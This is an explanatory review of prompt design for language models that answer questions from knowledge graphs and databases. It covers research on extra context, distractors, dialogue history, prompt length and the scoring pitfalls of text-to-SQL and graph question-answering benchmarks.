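# Prompt design for language models that reason over structured data: the effects of extra context and the evidence on prompt sensitivity

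## How structured data reaches a language model

Structured data is information held in a fixed form, such as a table of bank loans, a relational database of shop orders or a knowledge graph of facts about people and places. A language model takes in text, so anyone who wants it to answer questions from structured data has to decide which part of the data to put in the prompt, the text that the model receives, and how to write it. The prompt might also include earlier questions from the same conversation, the steps that a search has already taken, or a list of options to choose from. Researchers disagree about how much of this a prompt should contain. They also disagree about whether models really give different answers when only the layout of a prompt changes, or whether crude scoring makes it look that way.

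### Triples, tables and schemas

A knowledge graph is a set of facts stored as triples, each linking one entity to another by a named relation. Two triples make a very small one:

```
(Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw)
(Warsaw, located on river, Vistula)
```

Answering the question "Which river flows through the city where Marie Curie was born?" takes two steps through this graph, and the literature calls each step a hop. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (Sun, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines such a graph as a set of triples (e, r, e′), where e and e′ are entities and r is a relation. Because the triples form a set, they have no order, which matters later on.

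A relational database keeps its facts in tables instead. Here is one with three rows:

| order_id | customer_id | year | amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 2022 | 95 |
| 2 | 17 | 2023 | 90 |
| 3 | 25 | 2023 | 60 |

The schema is the plan of such a database: its tables, their columns, and the links between them.

```
Orders(order_id, customer_id, year, amount)
Customers(customer_id, name, city)
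Orders.customer_id refers to Customers.customer_id
```

The schema contains none of the data. It shows that every order has a year, but not which years occur or whether the database spells a city "Lyon" or "LYON".

Serialization means writing a table, graph or schema as text so that it fits in a prompt. The two triples above could also be written as a pair of English sentences or as JSON, a common data notation. The choice of notation may affect how well a model answers. Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024) compared notations in *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* and found that models answered factual questions better from shuffled triples than from fluent prose.

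### Walking a graph one relation at a time

In knowledge-graph question answering, a system receives a question and a graph and must return the entities that answer the question. Much of the research uses two collections of test questions, WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), both built on Freebase, a large collaborative knowledge graph. *RouterKGQA* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of the WebQSP test questions need a single hop and 76% of those in CWQ need two or more. The benchmarks usually supply the topic entities, which are the entities mentioned in the question, already matched to nodes in the graph. A system that had to find them itself would presumably do worse.

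Freebase is far too big to fit in a prompt. A common solution is a graph controller, ordinary program code that moves through the graph and prompts the model to choose which relation to follow next. *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential version, with a worked example that starts at Canberra. The code looks up every relation attached to Canberra, and the model picks the three most promising, "capital of", "country" and "territory". The code follows these to the entities they lead to, Australia and the Australian Capital Territory, which the model also scores. The code then prompts the model to judge whether the paths found so far are enough to answer the question. If they are not, a new round begins from the ends of the remaining paths.

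These surviving partial paths are called beams, and the procedure is a beam search. Keeping several beams means that one bad early choice need not ruin the search, but it multiplies the calls to the model. With N beams and D rounds, Think-on-Graph needs up to N calls per round to choose relations, N to choose entities and one to check whether it can stop, plus a final call for the answer. The maximum is therefore 2ND + D + 1 calls, or 22 when N and D are both three. Many searches stop early, and the average was 11.2 calls per question on WebQSP and 14.3 on CWQ.

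*Bounded Path Context* (Shan and Luo, 2026) searches more widely, going up to five hops deep and retaining as many as sixteen paths. When the prompts showed the full path, the system made about 30 calls per WebQSP question and 39 per CWQ question. Adding a line to the relation-selection prompt therefore means that the model processes that line dozens of times per question.

Their relation-selection prompt has four fields. An invented example, in the same pattern:

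```
Question: Which river flows through the city where Marie Curie was born?
Path so far: Marie Curie -> place of birth -> Warsaw
Current entity: Warsaw
Candidate relations: capital of; located on river; population; twin city
```

The correct reply is "located on river". The code then follows that relation to the Vistula and adds it to the path. The second field is the path history, which lists the entities and relations already traversed. The fourth is the candidate list, the options the model chooses from. The three wrong relations in that list are distractors, a term that also covers irrelevant passages anywhere in a prompt.

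The controller stores the exact path separately from the prompt, so a designer can leave it out of the prompt without losing anything the code needs. Published systems differ in what they include. Think-on-Graph's relation-selection prompt contains worked examples, the question, the entity and its relations, but no path; explored paths appear only in the later prompts that check for sufficiency and produce the answer. *GraphWalker* (2026) includes a field for the model's reasoning from its previous turn. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) includes the path so far and a description of the current node, but its model uses this prompt to choose paths for writing new questions, not to answer existing ones.

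A newer design removes much of the controller. *Search-on-Graph* (2025) lets a single model choose its path with its full reasoning history in view, and Search-on-Graph-R1 trains a small model to work this way. The model calls a search tool, and the program appends each call and its result to a running context. The trained model scores 91.7% on WebQSP and 88.7% on CWQ, compared with 82.6% and 69.5% for Think-on-Graph with GPT-4. Before training, the same small model with the same tool answered only about half of the WebQSP questions correctly, so the gap should not be credited to the visible history.

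### Writing a query from a question and a schema

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query in the language SQL. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, state it as a search for the most probable query given the question and the schema. Their own example fits the table above. "How many orders were placed in 2023?" becomes

```
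SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;
```

The model has to match "how many" to a count and "in 2023" to a condition on the year column. The program then runs the query, which here returns 2. Unlike the graph walk, this can take a single call, and the model doesn't need to see any rows. Queries are harder to write in practice because questions often combine several tables and schemas can have more than a thousand columns. The best published result that Dave and colleagues list on BIRD, a standard benchmark with 95 databases, is 81.67%.

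Suppose the user then asks, "How many of those were over 80 euros?" The question makes no sense without the previous one. A model that receives the earlier question can count the 2023 orders above 80 euros and get 1, but a model that receives only the new question and the schema may well count all orders above 80 euros and get 2. That query is valid SQL and runs without an error, so the user gets no sign that the answer is wrong.

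The dialogue history is the earlier user and assistant turns included in a prompt. *Memory Architectures for Multi-Turn Text-to-SQL* (Tummalapenta and Addanki, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around follow-up questions. In one session, an analyst asks for Apple's revenue in 2022 and 2023, then asks, "Which year was higher?" By design, 1,100 of the benchmark's 1,400 turns depend on an earlier turn.

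### Changes of information and changes of form

An edit to either kind of prompt can change the information the model receives or only how that information is presented. Deleting the path from the Warsaw prompt, adding ten more candidate relations or leaving out the earlier question about 2023 changes the information. Writing "Q -" in place of "Question:", separating the candidates with commas, numbering them or listing them in another order changes only the presentation. This second kind of edit is a meaning-preserving change, which alters wording, punctuation or layout but leaves the task and its information the same. A rough test is whether a careful person could reconstruct each version from the other without looking anything up.

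Changing the information in a prompt can legitimately raise or lower a model's score. One test question in Think-on-Graph asks who influenced Arthur Miller and was himself influenced by Lucian. When the search reaches William Shakespeare, the name alone doesn't show which half of the question has been dealt with, but the path to it does. Extra context can also mislead even a careful reader. If a user asks about 2023 and then asks "How many orders came from Lyon?", a human colleague might also wonder whether the year still applies. Similarly, a short list of candidate relations may omit the right one, which makes it impossible for any model to choose it, while a long list contains more plausible wrong options. A drop in accuracy after such a change therefore doesn't prove that the model is defective, since the added text may have been misleading or the deleted text may have been needed.

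When a prompt's form changes but its meaning does not, the evidence for each possible answer stays the same, so an ideal system would give the same answers with the same probabilities. Any variation comes from the model or the scoring. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's outputs or scores vary under these meaning-preserving changes. A common summary is the spread, the best score minus the worst over a set of equivalent prompts. If three layouts of one prompt score 58%, 61% and 64%, the spread is six percentage points.

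The order of the options is a matter of form because the relations leaving Warsaw are an unordered set in the graph. The model has to choose a relation, not a position in the list, so "located on river" is still the right answer if the list is reversed.

Changing the order of items sometimes changes the information the model receives. Shan and Luo sort the relations and show the model only the first fifty, so for an entity with eighty relations, a different sorting rule would change which ones the model can choose. Reordering also changes the information when a prompt says its options are ranked by relevance, or when the items are hops in a path or turns in a conversation.

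Swapping the letters A, B and C for numbers changes only the form of a prompt, but renaming a column from "amt" to "amount" also gives the model information. Paraphrasing the question can change which column it seems to refer to. SQL2NL, a paraphrase test that Dave and colleagues describe, therefore generates its rewordings from the correct query and the schema, not from the original question alone.

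Deleting the path from a prompt usually deletes a line of layout as well, so an experimenter can easily change both content and format by accident. A careful ablation, an experiment that removes or varies one component and holds the rest fixed, avoids this. In their study of how much of the path the model should see, Shan and Luo keep the history field even when it is empty and print an explicit marker that there is no history, so the prompt's format stays the same while its content changes.

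### Scoring the answers

The usual measure for text-to-SQL is execution accuracy, the share of generated queries that return the same result as the reference query. Tummalapenta and Addanki count a query as correct only if it and the reference both run without error and their results match exactly after the rows are sorted.

The measure can pass a wrong query by chance. On the three-row table above, a query with the condition "year >= 2023" also returns 2, because the table holds no later orders. The measure can also fail a good query whose results differ from the reference only in column order, as *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) points out. Running each query on several databases with the same schema but different contents catches many of the chance matches.

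Faulty references are harder to deal with. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) had experts check two widely used benchmarks and found annotation errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow. Such errors can skew a comparison between two prompts even when both are tested on the same questions, because a faulty reference can cause one prompt's wrong query to be marked correct and the other's correct query to be marked wrong. Jin and Zhu found that these errors can distort rankings as well as scores.

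Graph questions often have several right answers, which calls for other measures. Take "Which countries border Luxembourg?", with the correct set Belgium, France and Germany, and suppose that a system returns, in this order, the Netherlands, Belgium, France and Switzerland. Two of its four answers are right, so precision is 2/4. It found two of the three correct ones, so recall is 2/3. Answer-set F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall between the predicted and the correct set:

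F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57

Hits@1, as Shan and Luo define it, checks only the first answer. The Netherlands is wrong, so the system scores 0 on this question. Other researchers award the point if any predicted answer is correct, which would give the same reply a 1. *LLM-based Discriminative Reasoning for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2024) calls this a miscalculation that inflates scores. Yuan and colleagues use the looser rule deliberately, because a database query returns its answers in no meaningful order, so which one comes first may be an accident of the query engine. That is a reasonable concern, but the rule would also give full marks to a system that listed every country in Europe. F1 is the safer guide for questions with many answers, and the two scores can differ widely. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, Think-on-Graph with the small model GPT-4o-mini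 scored 77.2% on WebQSP by their Hits@1 and 50.0% by F1.

F1 scores can also mislead, because they depend on how results are averaged over questions. Suppose one question has ten correct entities and a system returns only one of them, while another has one correct entity and the system returns it along with nine wrong ones. Each question has an F1 of 0.18, so the mean F1 is also 0.18. *LLM-based Discriminative Reasoning for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* instead averages precision and recall over the questions first, then computes F1 from those averages. In this example, both averages are 0.55, which gives an F1 of 0.55.

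All these graph measures also depend on deciding when two names match. Heuristic scoring marks answers by fixed rules, such as matching strings or comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. A string rule may reject "Deutschland" where the reference has "Germany". An LLM judge, a language model used to mark another model's answers, can accept the two as the same country, but it can also make mistakes of its own.

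## Two views on context: show everything, or only what the decision needs

The Warsaw prompt could include the whole path so far, every relation that leaves the city and all of the user's earlier questions, or only the question, the current entity and a handful of relations. Some people treat the fuller prompt as the safe default because the model might need any of it, while others would leave out whatever the next decision doesn't require. Much of the evidence comes from tasks without tables or graphs, such as arithmetic problems, document search and long chats.

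### The case for full context

An ideal reasoner can't do worse, on average, by receiving more information, since it can ignore whatever it doesn't need. Let X be a short prompt, Y some extra text and a a possible answer. A reasoner that knows the true probabilities picks the most probable answer every time, so its expected accuracy is the average of the highest probability, and

```
E[ max_a P(a | X, Y) ]  ≥  E[ max_a P(a | X) ]
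```

Suppose 60% of the people who type "How many of those were over 80 euros?" have just asked about the 2023 orders, and the rest have asked about all orders. An ideal reasoner that can't see the earlier question does best by assuming 2023, and is right 60% of the time. If it can see the earlier question, it is always right. If the extra text were a remark about the weather, accuracy would stay at 60%. Extra text can mislead an ideal reasoner on a single question, as the question about Lyon might, but it can't lower the reasoner's average accuracy.

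Omissions are also hard to repair, because a model can't use an item that a filter has removed, whereas it may ignore an irrelevant item that was left in. Maamari, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *The Death of Schema Linking?* about database columns. They found that the models best at writing SQL were also the least sensitive to irrelevant columns. *Supersede* (2026) tests chat assistants on questions about facts that changed during a conversation, and compares a model that sees the full conversation with one that sees only a compressed memory of it. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly with the full conversation and 77% with the memory. Most errors arose because the memory had lost the fact or kept an outdated version. When a user asked how many Korean restaurants they had tried, the assistant replied that they hadn't mentioned any, although the correct answer was four.

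It can be hard to tell in advance which text will help. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" were words like "love" and "football", but shifted to "Spanish" and "Spain" when a sentence stating that the primary language in Russia is Russian came first. A strict relevance filter might well have removed the sentence about Russia.

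Showing the model its own earlier steps has also worked well. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. ReAct prompting alternates such steps with actions, such as searches. In both methods, the model reads its earlier steps when it produces the next one. Shan and Luo attribute the habit of showing the full graph path to the success of these methods, and accept that visible steps can help when the model has to carry information through a task.

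### The case for minimal context

The inequality assumes a reasoner that weighs every piece of text correctly and uses no resources to read it. Language models meet neither condition, and extra text can distract them. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that when models see their own previous answers, an earlier mistake can spread into later replies.

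Every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, also takes computation to process, and a graph walk processes the same tokens repeatedly. If a path grows to five hops and each prompt shows the full path so far, the five relation-selection prompts contain zero, one, two, three and four earlier hops, ten in total. If each prompt shows only the latest hop, the total is four. In general, the amount of path text grows with the square of the depth when prompts show the full path, and in proportion to the depth when they show only the latest hop. Shan and Luo add that longer prompts take up memory, can slow the system and may compete with the candidate relations for the model's attention.

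Those who favor showing only what the decision needs argue mainly that the path has two uses in a graph search. It records where the search has been, and it may help the model choose the next relation. The controller's own copy already provides the record, and the controller can bring the full path back when the model has to extract the final answer. Chain-of-thought offers weaker support for full context here, because a model working through an arithmetic problem usually has no such outside record.

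The inequality is consistent with this view. If the short prompt already contains everything in the extra text that bears on the answer, the two sides are equal, and even an ideal reasoner loses nothing when the extra text is left out.

### Early tests: irrelevant sentences and buried documents

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school arithmetic problems that at least one prompting method could solve and made many versions of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is Jessica's age. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. With chain-of-thought prompting, OpenAI's Codex model answered 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 versions correctly, compared with 95.0% of the original problems.

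Codex solved every version of only 6% of the problems. This is less bad than it sounds, because the sample had about 40 versions of each problem. A model that got 95% of versions right, with its errors scattered at random, would solve every version of only about 13% of the problems.

Accuracy was 63.1% when the irrelevant sentence shared the problem's topic and 80.7% when it didn't. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised the overall score to 77.8%, and taking a majority vote over 20 sampled answers raised it to 88.1%. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, later generated problems with precisely controlled distractors. They found that the distractors impaired both the model's choice of reasoning steps and its arithmetic, so the errors aren't limited to using the wrong number.

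The position of relevant information in a prompt also affects accuracy. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models a question and 20 Wikipedia passages. One passage contained the answer, and the other nineteen were the closest matches a search system found that did not contain it. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 75.8% when the right passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. It scored 56.1% with no passages at all, so it did worse with the right passage in the middle than with no passages. With only the right passage, it scored 88.3%. Adding the nineteen distractors lowered accuracy by 12.5 points even when the right passage came first.

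### Length or content?

Adding distractors also makes a prompt longer, so worse performance could come from the distractors or from the added length. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the two. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. In a separate run, they had the model copy out the evidence word for word to check that it could still find the evidence.

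On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B copied the text perfectly for 97% of problems, with or without 30,000 tokens of essays inserted. But adding the essays lowered its accuracy on the questions from 63.2% to 39.0%. With blank spaces instead of essays, accuracy still fell by 20.2 points. It fell by 21.1 points when the filler was masked, so that the model could not attend to it but the evidence stayed just as far from the question. With the blank spaces first and the evidence right before the question, accuracy fell by 19.4 points.

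The larger commercial models mostly did better. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU and Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9. A Claude model lost 67.6 points and scored 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Poor reasoning alone wouldn't normally push a score below chance, so badly formatted replies or refusals may have contributed. The researchers ran each experiment once.

The proposed remedy is to have the model cut the context down to what it needs. The model first copies out the relevant text, then answers from that copy in a new prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of irrelevant essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral-7B's score on school arithmetic from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the model can find the relevant text, which was easy in these experiments.

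Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes the claim about length. Small open models had to look up a code in a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." With 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B still got 96–99% right. Masking the same text cut its accuracy to 48–54%. Masking itself appears to lower accuracy, because it leaves long gaps in the numbering of positions that don't occur in training. Blank spaces also lowered accuracy more than ordinary text did. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with as many blanks. Du and colleagues' two cleanest tests may therefore overstate how much length hurts performance, though Liu didn't test visible neutral text on MMLU at the lengths they used. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*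 (2026) likewise found that padding barely changed performance.

The other half of Liu's title should be read with more caution. Sentences in the same format as the evidence cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to 11–21%, but most of the drop came from sentences that gave the river a different code. Nothing in the prompt indicated which code was right, so a careful human could only have guessed. Sentences about things other than the river did little harm in prompts of up to 2,048 tokens.

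A fairer test of distraction uses wrong answers that a careful reader could rule out. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) took a long text and inserted one sentence about the best writing tip the narrator got from a college classmate. They then added distractors, which were sentences about a professor's tip or the classmate's worst advice. Across 18 models, one distractor lowered performance and four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer inputs.

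Hong and colleagues also asked models 306 questions about long chat histories. Every model did better with the roughly 300 relevant tokens than with the full history of about 113,000. However, they built the short versions from labels that marked where the answers were. A working system would have to find those tokens itself, and the lost restaurants in *Supersede* show what happens when it fails. Hong and colleagues work at Chroma, which builds retrieval tools for AI applications, so they have a commercial interest in short prompts.

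### Do newer models still have the problem?

Distractors still lower scores in tests from 2026, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the model and the text. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to 11 test sets. Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 77.8 on clean prompts, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated chat and 48.0 with a misleading passage written for the question. These are harmonic means, which give great weight to the worst scores. The ordinary average also falls sharply, from 80.2 on clean prompts to 57.0 with the misleading passages.

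Results on logic puzzles are more mixed. In *QMFOL* (2026), twenty distractors lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 85.9% to 76.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lost less. Qwen3-32B lost 26 points, but only about one point in a control designed to separate the effect of prompt length from that of the distractors. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports that most of its open-weight models coped with 32 irrelevant rules and several made no errors with 128. However, one DeepSeek model fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules. Neither larger models nor models trained to reason were consistently more resistant.

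Length alone now seems to do little harm to strong models on some tasks. In a test described in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 44.2% on a prompt of abstract puzzles about 99,000 tokens long and 42.0% when the prompt was padded to 790,000, a difference that chance could explain. Tasks that draw on the whole input are harder. *LEAPS* (2026) covers 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens, and finds that they get worse at tracking changing states and learning patterns as the input grows. All the models in *CL-bench* (2026) also did worse with longer contexts, but those contexts contained more to learn, so length may not be the only cause.

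The position of evidence in a prompt can still affect how much a model uses it. Hong and colleagues found no notable effect of position in their simple search test, but all three models in *General Decision Models* (2026) made least use of evidence near the middle. A designer probably shouldn't count on either result carrying over to a new task.

Shrinking a working system's prompts can improve its results or make them worse. *You don't need long context* (2026) caps the context of agents on long tasks and compacts earlier material when the context nears the limit. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 improved at every cap tested, by as much as 5.6 points. On another set of tasks, the tightest cap, 16,000 tokens, lowered its score by 1.2 points. *Supersede* found that compressing a conversation lowered GPT-5.4's score by 15 points. One likely reason for the difference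 is that a command-line agent can reopen a file, whereas a chat assistant that has only its memory can't recover a remark dropped from it.

### Where the two views part

The disagreement comes down to three questions about any text that a designer might leave out.

Whether to omit material depends on whether the decision needs it. The name Warsaw and the original question are probably enough to choose "located on river", but for the question about Arthur Miller and Lucian, the name Shakespeare isn't enough without the path.

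Systems differ in whether they can store material outside the prompt and bring it back in time. A graph controller can do this with a path. But a text-to-SQL system that receives only "How many of those were over 80 euros?" can't recover what "those" refers to unless another part of the program has stored it.

Finding out whether a model misuses extra material in its prompt requires testing that model on the specific decision, with and without the material. Argument alone isn't enough, because Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4 reacted very differently to the same twenty distractors.

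## Dialogue history: which earlier turns help and which mislead

Tummalapenta and Addanki designed EnterpriseMem-Bench, a benchmark of follow-up questions, to measure how much accuracy a text-to-SQL system loses without the earlier turns and how many of those turns it needs to regain that accuracy. The benchmark has 1,400 questions in 300 sessions about loans at a Czech bank, the financial filings of 20 large American companies and a standard sample database of company sales. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered every question under five conditions.

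| Content of the prompt besides schema and question | Accuracy, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| No history | 15.3–19.0% |
| Last two turns | 74.5–86.4% |
| Last five turns | 73.8–87.9% |
| Last five turns and three similar past turns | 69.4–88.8% |
| All of that and one hint about the schema | 70.8–89.2% |

Without history, almost all of the models' correct answers came from the questions that open each session, which don't depend on earlier turns. These make up 300 of the 1,400 questions, and the models got 67–73% of them right, which adds 14 to 16 percentage points to their overall accuracy. On the other 1,100 questions, accuracy without history works out to about 1–4%. On third-turn questions, all five models scored 0% without history and 88–100% with the last two turns in the prompt.

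Two turns of history were usually enough, even when the user had given the details much earlier. One nine-turn session opens with a request for Apple's revenue in 2022 and 2023 and ends with "And total liabilities?" The question that named Apple and the years is eight turns back, outside the two-turn window. Yet the models answered 74–97% of ninth-turn questions correctly with only those two turns, probably because each stored turn includes the SQL query the model wrote. A query for Apple's total assets has to name Apple and both years, so the constraints carry over from one query to the next.

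More history had mixed effects. In Tummalapenta and Addanki's per-database results for the three Claude models, going from two turns to five changed accuracy by between −6.3 and +1.2 points, and adding three similar past turns changed it by between −12.6 and +4.5. The search for similar turns also covers other sessions, so a question about Apple might retrieve an old question about Microsoft.

The schema hint's effect varied the most, from −10.8 to +14.1 points, and both extremes came from Claude Opus 4.6 on different databases. The hints' content probably can't explain either result, because it mostly repeats instructions already in every prompt, such as how to link the bank's loans to its clients. The researchers ran each condition only once, so chance may account for part of these differences. Together, the additions to the two-turn window changed accuracy by −15.9 to +12.6 points.

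The benchmark's design limits what we can conclude from the large gain with two turns of history. Tummalapenta and Addanki wrote the follow-up questions to be unanswerable without the earlier turns, so performance was almost bound to collapse without them. The result doesn't show how often real users ask such questions.

The four conditions with history also add more than history. Before each question, the program extracts values from earlier turns and puts them in a separate block, roughly like this:

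```
Resolved context: ticker = AAPL; metric = revenue; older_year = 2022; newer_year = 2023
Question: Which year was higher?
```

The prompt instructs the model to treat these values as authoritative, and the program uses the benchmark's own labels to choose which ones to look up. A model could answer from this block without reading the conversation. No condition includes only the raw turns or only the extracted values, so the experiment can't show which of them restored the accuracy. A working system would also have to identify the values a question needs without the benchmark's labels.

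### Requests that arrive in pieces

Each question in EnterpriseMem-Bench has its own answer, but users also spread a single request over several messages, which the model then has to combine. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces. One instruction asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can build 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages.

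GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The tested model could make several attempts, and the conversation ended when it answered correctly or the pieces ran out. As a control, the researchers also put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. Three of their six tasks involve structured data or formal commands: writing an SQL query for a given schema, writing function calls that carry out a request, and describing a table in a sentence. The figures below are averages over the 15 models.

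| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Function calls | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Table descriptions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |

The first two rows show the percentage of correct answers. The third measures word overlap with a reference description, so a score of 35 doesn't mean that 65% of the descriptions were wrong. Splitting the instructions reduced SQL accuracy somewhat even when all the pieces came in one message, but most of the drop appeared only when they arrived over several turns.

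According to Laban and colleagues, models tend to offer a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on that answer even after the user supplies the missing facts. They found support for this in a follow-up test that added a final user message to the conversation, listing again every piece of information the user had given. This raised GPT-4o's average over four tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when given the same list with no earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini rose from 50.4% to 66.5%, compared with 84.4% for the list alone.

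In both versions, the last message contains everything the model needs. The remaining gaps, 14 points for GPT-4o and 18 for GPT-4o-mini, must therefore come from the conversation before the list. The earlier user messages only reword the same information, so the model's own replies are the most likely cause.

Results also varied widely between runs. Laban and colleagues simulated each conversation ten times and measured the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores. For the split instructions, the gap averaged about 50 points. It was still around 30 with the temperature set to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from a model's output. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

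Spreading a task over several turns doesn't always cause the loss. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document about as well two sentences at a time as all at once, presumably because new sentences didn't change the earlier translations. A new condition in a database request, however, can change the whole query. The SQL scores may therefore be a better guide for structured data than an average over all kinds of chat, though the simulated users were more methodical than real ones.

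### Replacing the model's replies

The 15 models date from early 2025 or before, but newer ones still have the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, reused the split instructions with five models. On average over the six tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 13.7 points lower when the instructions came in pieces, Grok 4.5 scored 16.4 points lower, and the older GPT-4o scored 19.3 points lower.

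Li and colleagues then tested directly whether the models' own replies were to blame. They took finished conversations, left the user messages unchanged, and replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged". They then had the same model write its final answer again. For example, a database user might ask for the number of orders, then restrict the count to 2023, then to amounts over 80 euros. The model's input would contain all three messages but none of its earlier attempts at a query.

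Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100. The 95% interval for the gain of 2.7 points runs from 1.3 to 4.1, so the effect is probably real but small. The change varied widely between tasks. Scores on function calls rose by 22.3 points, while scores on writing Python code fell by 13.3. Scores on the SQL task rose by 3.6 points, but the interval for that gain includes zero.

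A plausible explanation is that a model can easily write a short function call from the user's messages alone, but writes a better program when it has an earlier draft. The effect also varied by model, as DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points on average while the other four gained.

The edit also shortens the prompt, which alone might have helped. Li and colleagues therefore also tested longer replacements, repeating "Acknowledged" to match each original reply's word count. On a subset of 264 conversations, the short replacements raised the average by 6.9 points and the long ones by 6.8, so the shorter prompt doesn't explain the gain. With the long replacements, the SQL task gained 14.0 points in this subset, but the interval runs from 2 to 28. The subset had at most 50 SQL conversations, so the smaller gain in the full set is the better estimate.

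On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). The share of correct answers rose from 69% to 75%. The 50.9% figure probably overstates how many failures the replies had caused, because results vary between runs and some failures would have become successes on a rerun even with the history unchanged. For the same reason, the 14.7% figure probably overstates how many successes the edit spoiled.

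To find out which replies matter, Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with the complete instruction. They replaced one reply at a time, then replayed the later user messages and let the model write new replies to them. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Averaged over conversations, 31.5% of the replacements improved the result, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% made it worse.

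The experiment's design is biased toward finding improvements. For tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the researchers chose only conversations that had failed, so no edit could make the score worse. All the harmful edits must come from the other two tasks, table descriptions and summaries. Each conversation also had about six replies to edit, which gave it about six chances to succeed by luck. When the researchers ran 60 of the most influential edits three times each, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time. Many of the effects seem real, but 63.7% probably overestimates how often a single bad reply is at fault.

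Deleting replies based only on age would have worked poorly in these conversations, because the distance between an edited reply and the user's final message was almost unrelated to the effect of the edit (correlation −0.005). The experiment also cannot show what would have happened if the assistant had really said "Acknowledged" throughout, because a real user would probably have responded differently or given up.

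### Evidence from real conversations

In ordinary chats, users change the subject, ask unrelated questions and refer to particular parts of a reply. Huang and colleagues took such conversations from two public collections and generated the next reply with four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2. They compared the full history with several shorter versions, using GPT-5 to judge which of two replies was better.

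Replacing the assistant's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, while keeping the user's messages in full, often worked better than keeping the full history. Keeping only the last exchange often worked about as well. Keeping all the user's messages but none of the replies lowered quality modestly, although the new replies stayed on topic about as well. Deleting everything except the current message lowered quality substantially.

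These results are less dramatic than the collapse in EnterpriseMem-Bench partly because many real messages need no history. Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of user turns after the first can be answered from the current message alone. Others need only the user's earlier messages. In one conversation about storage drives, the user's five corrections to the proposed design were specific enough that a model could start again from the original request.

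Some messages can only be understood with the assistant's earlier text. One user asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working." A model can't tell which reference came second without the assistant's reply, but it doesn't need the rest of the conversation.

The model's earlier replies can also mislead it. One user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked to use another method, t-SNE. The model wrote correct t-SNE code when its old reply was left out of the prompt, but when the reply was included, it carried over a setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug. A second model checked GPT-5.2's replies for such carryover and found it in 104 of 729 turns (14.3%), across 59 of 150 conversations.

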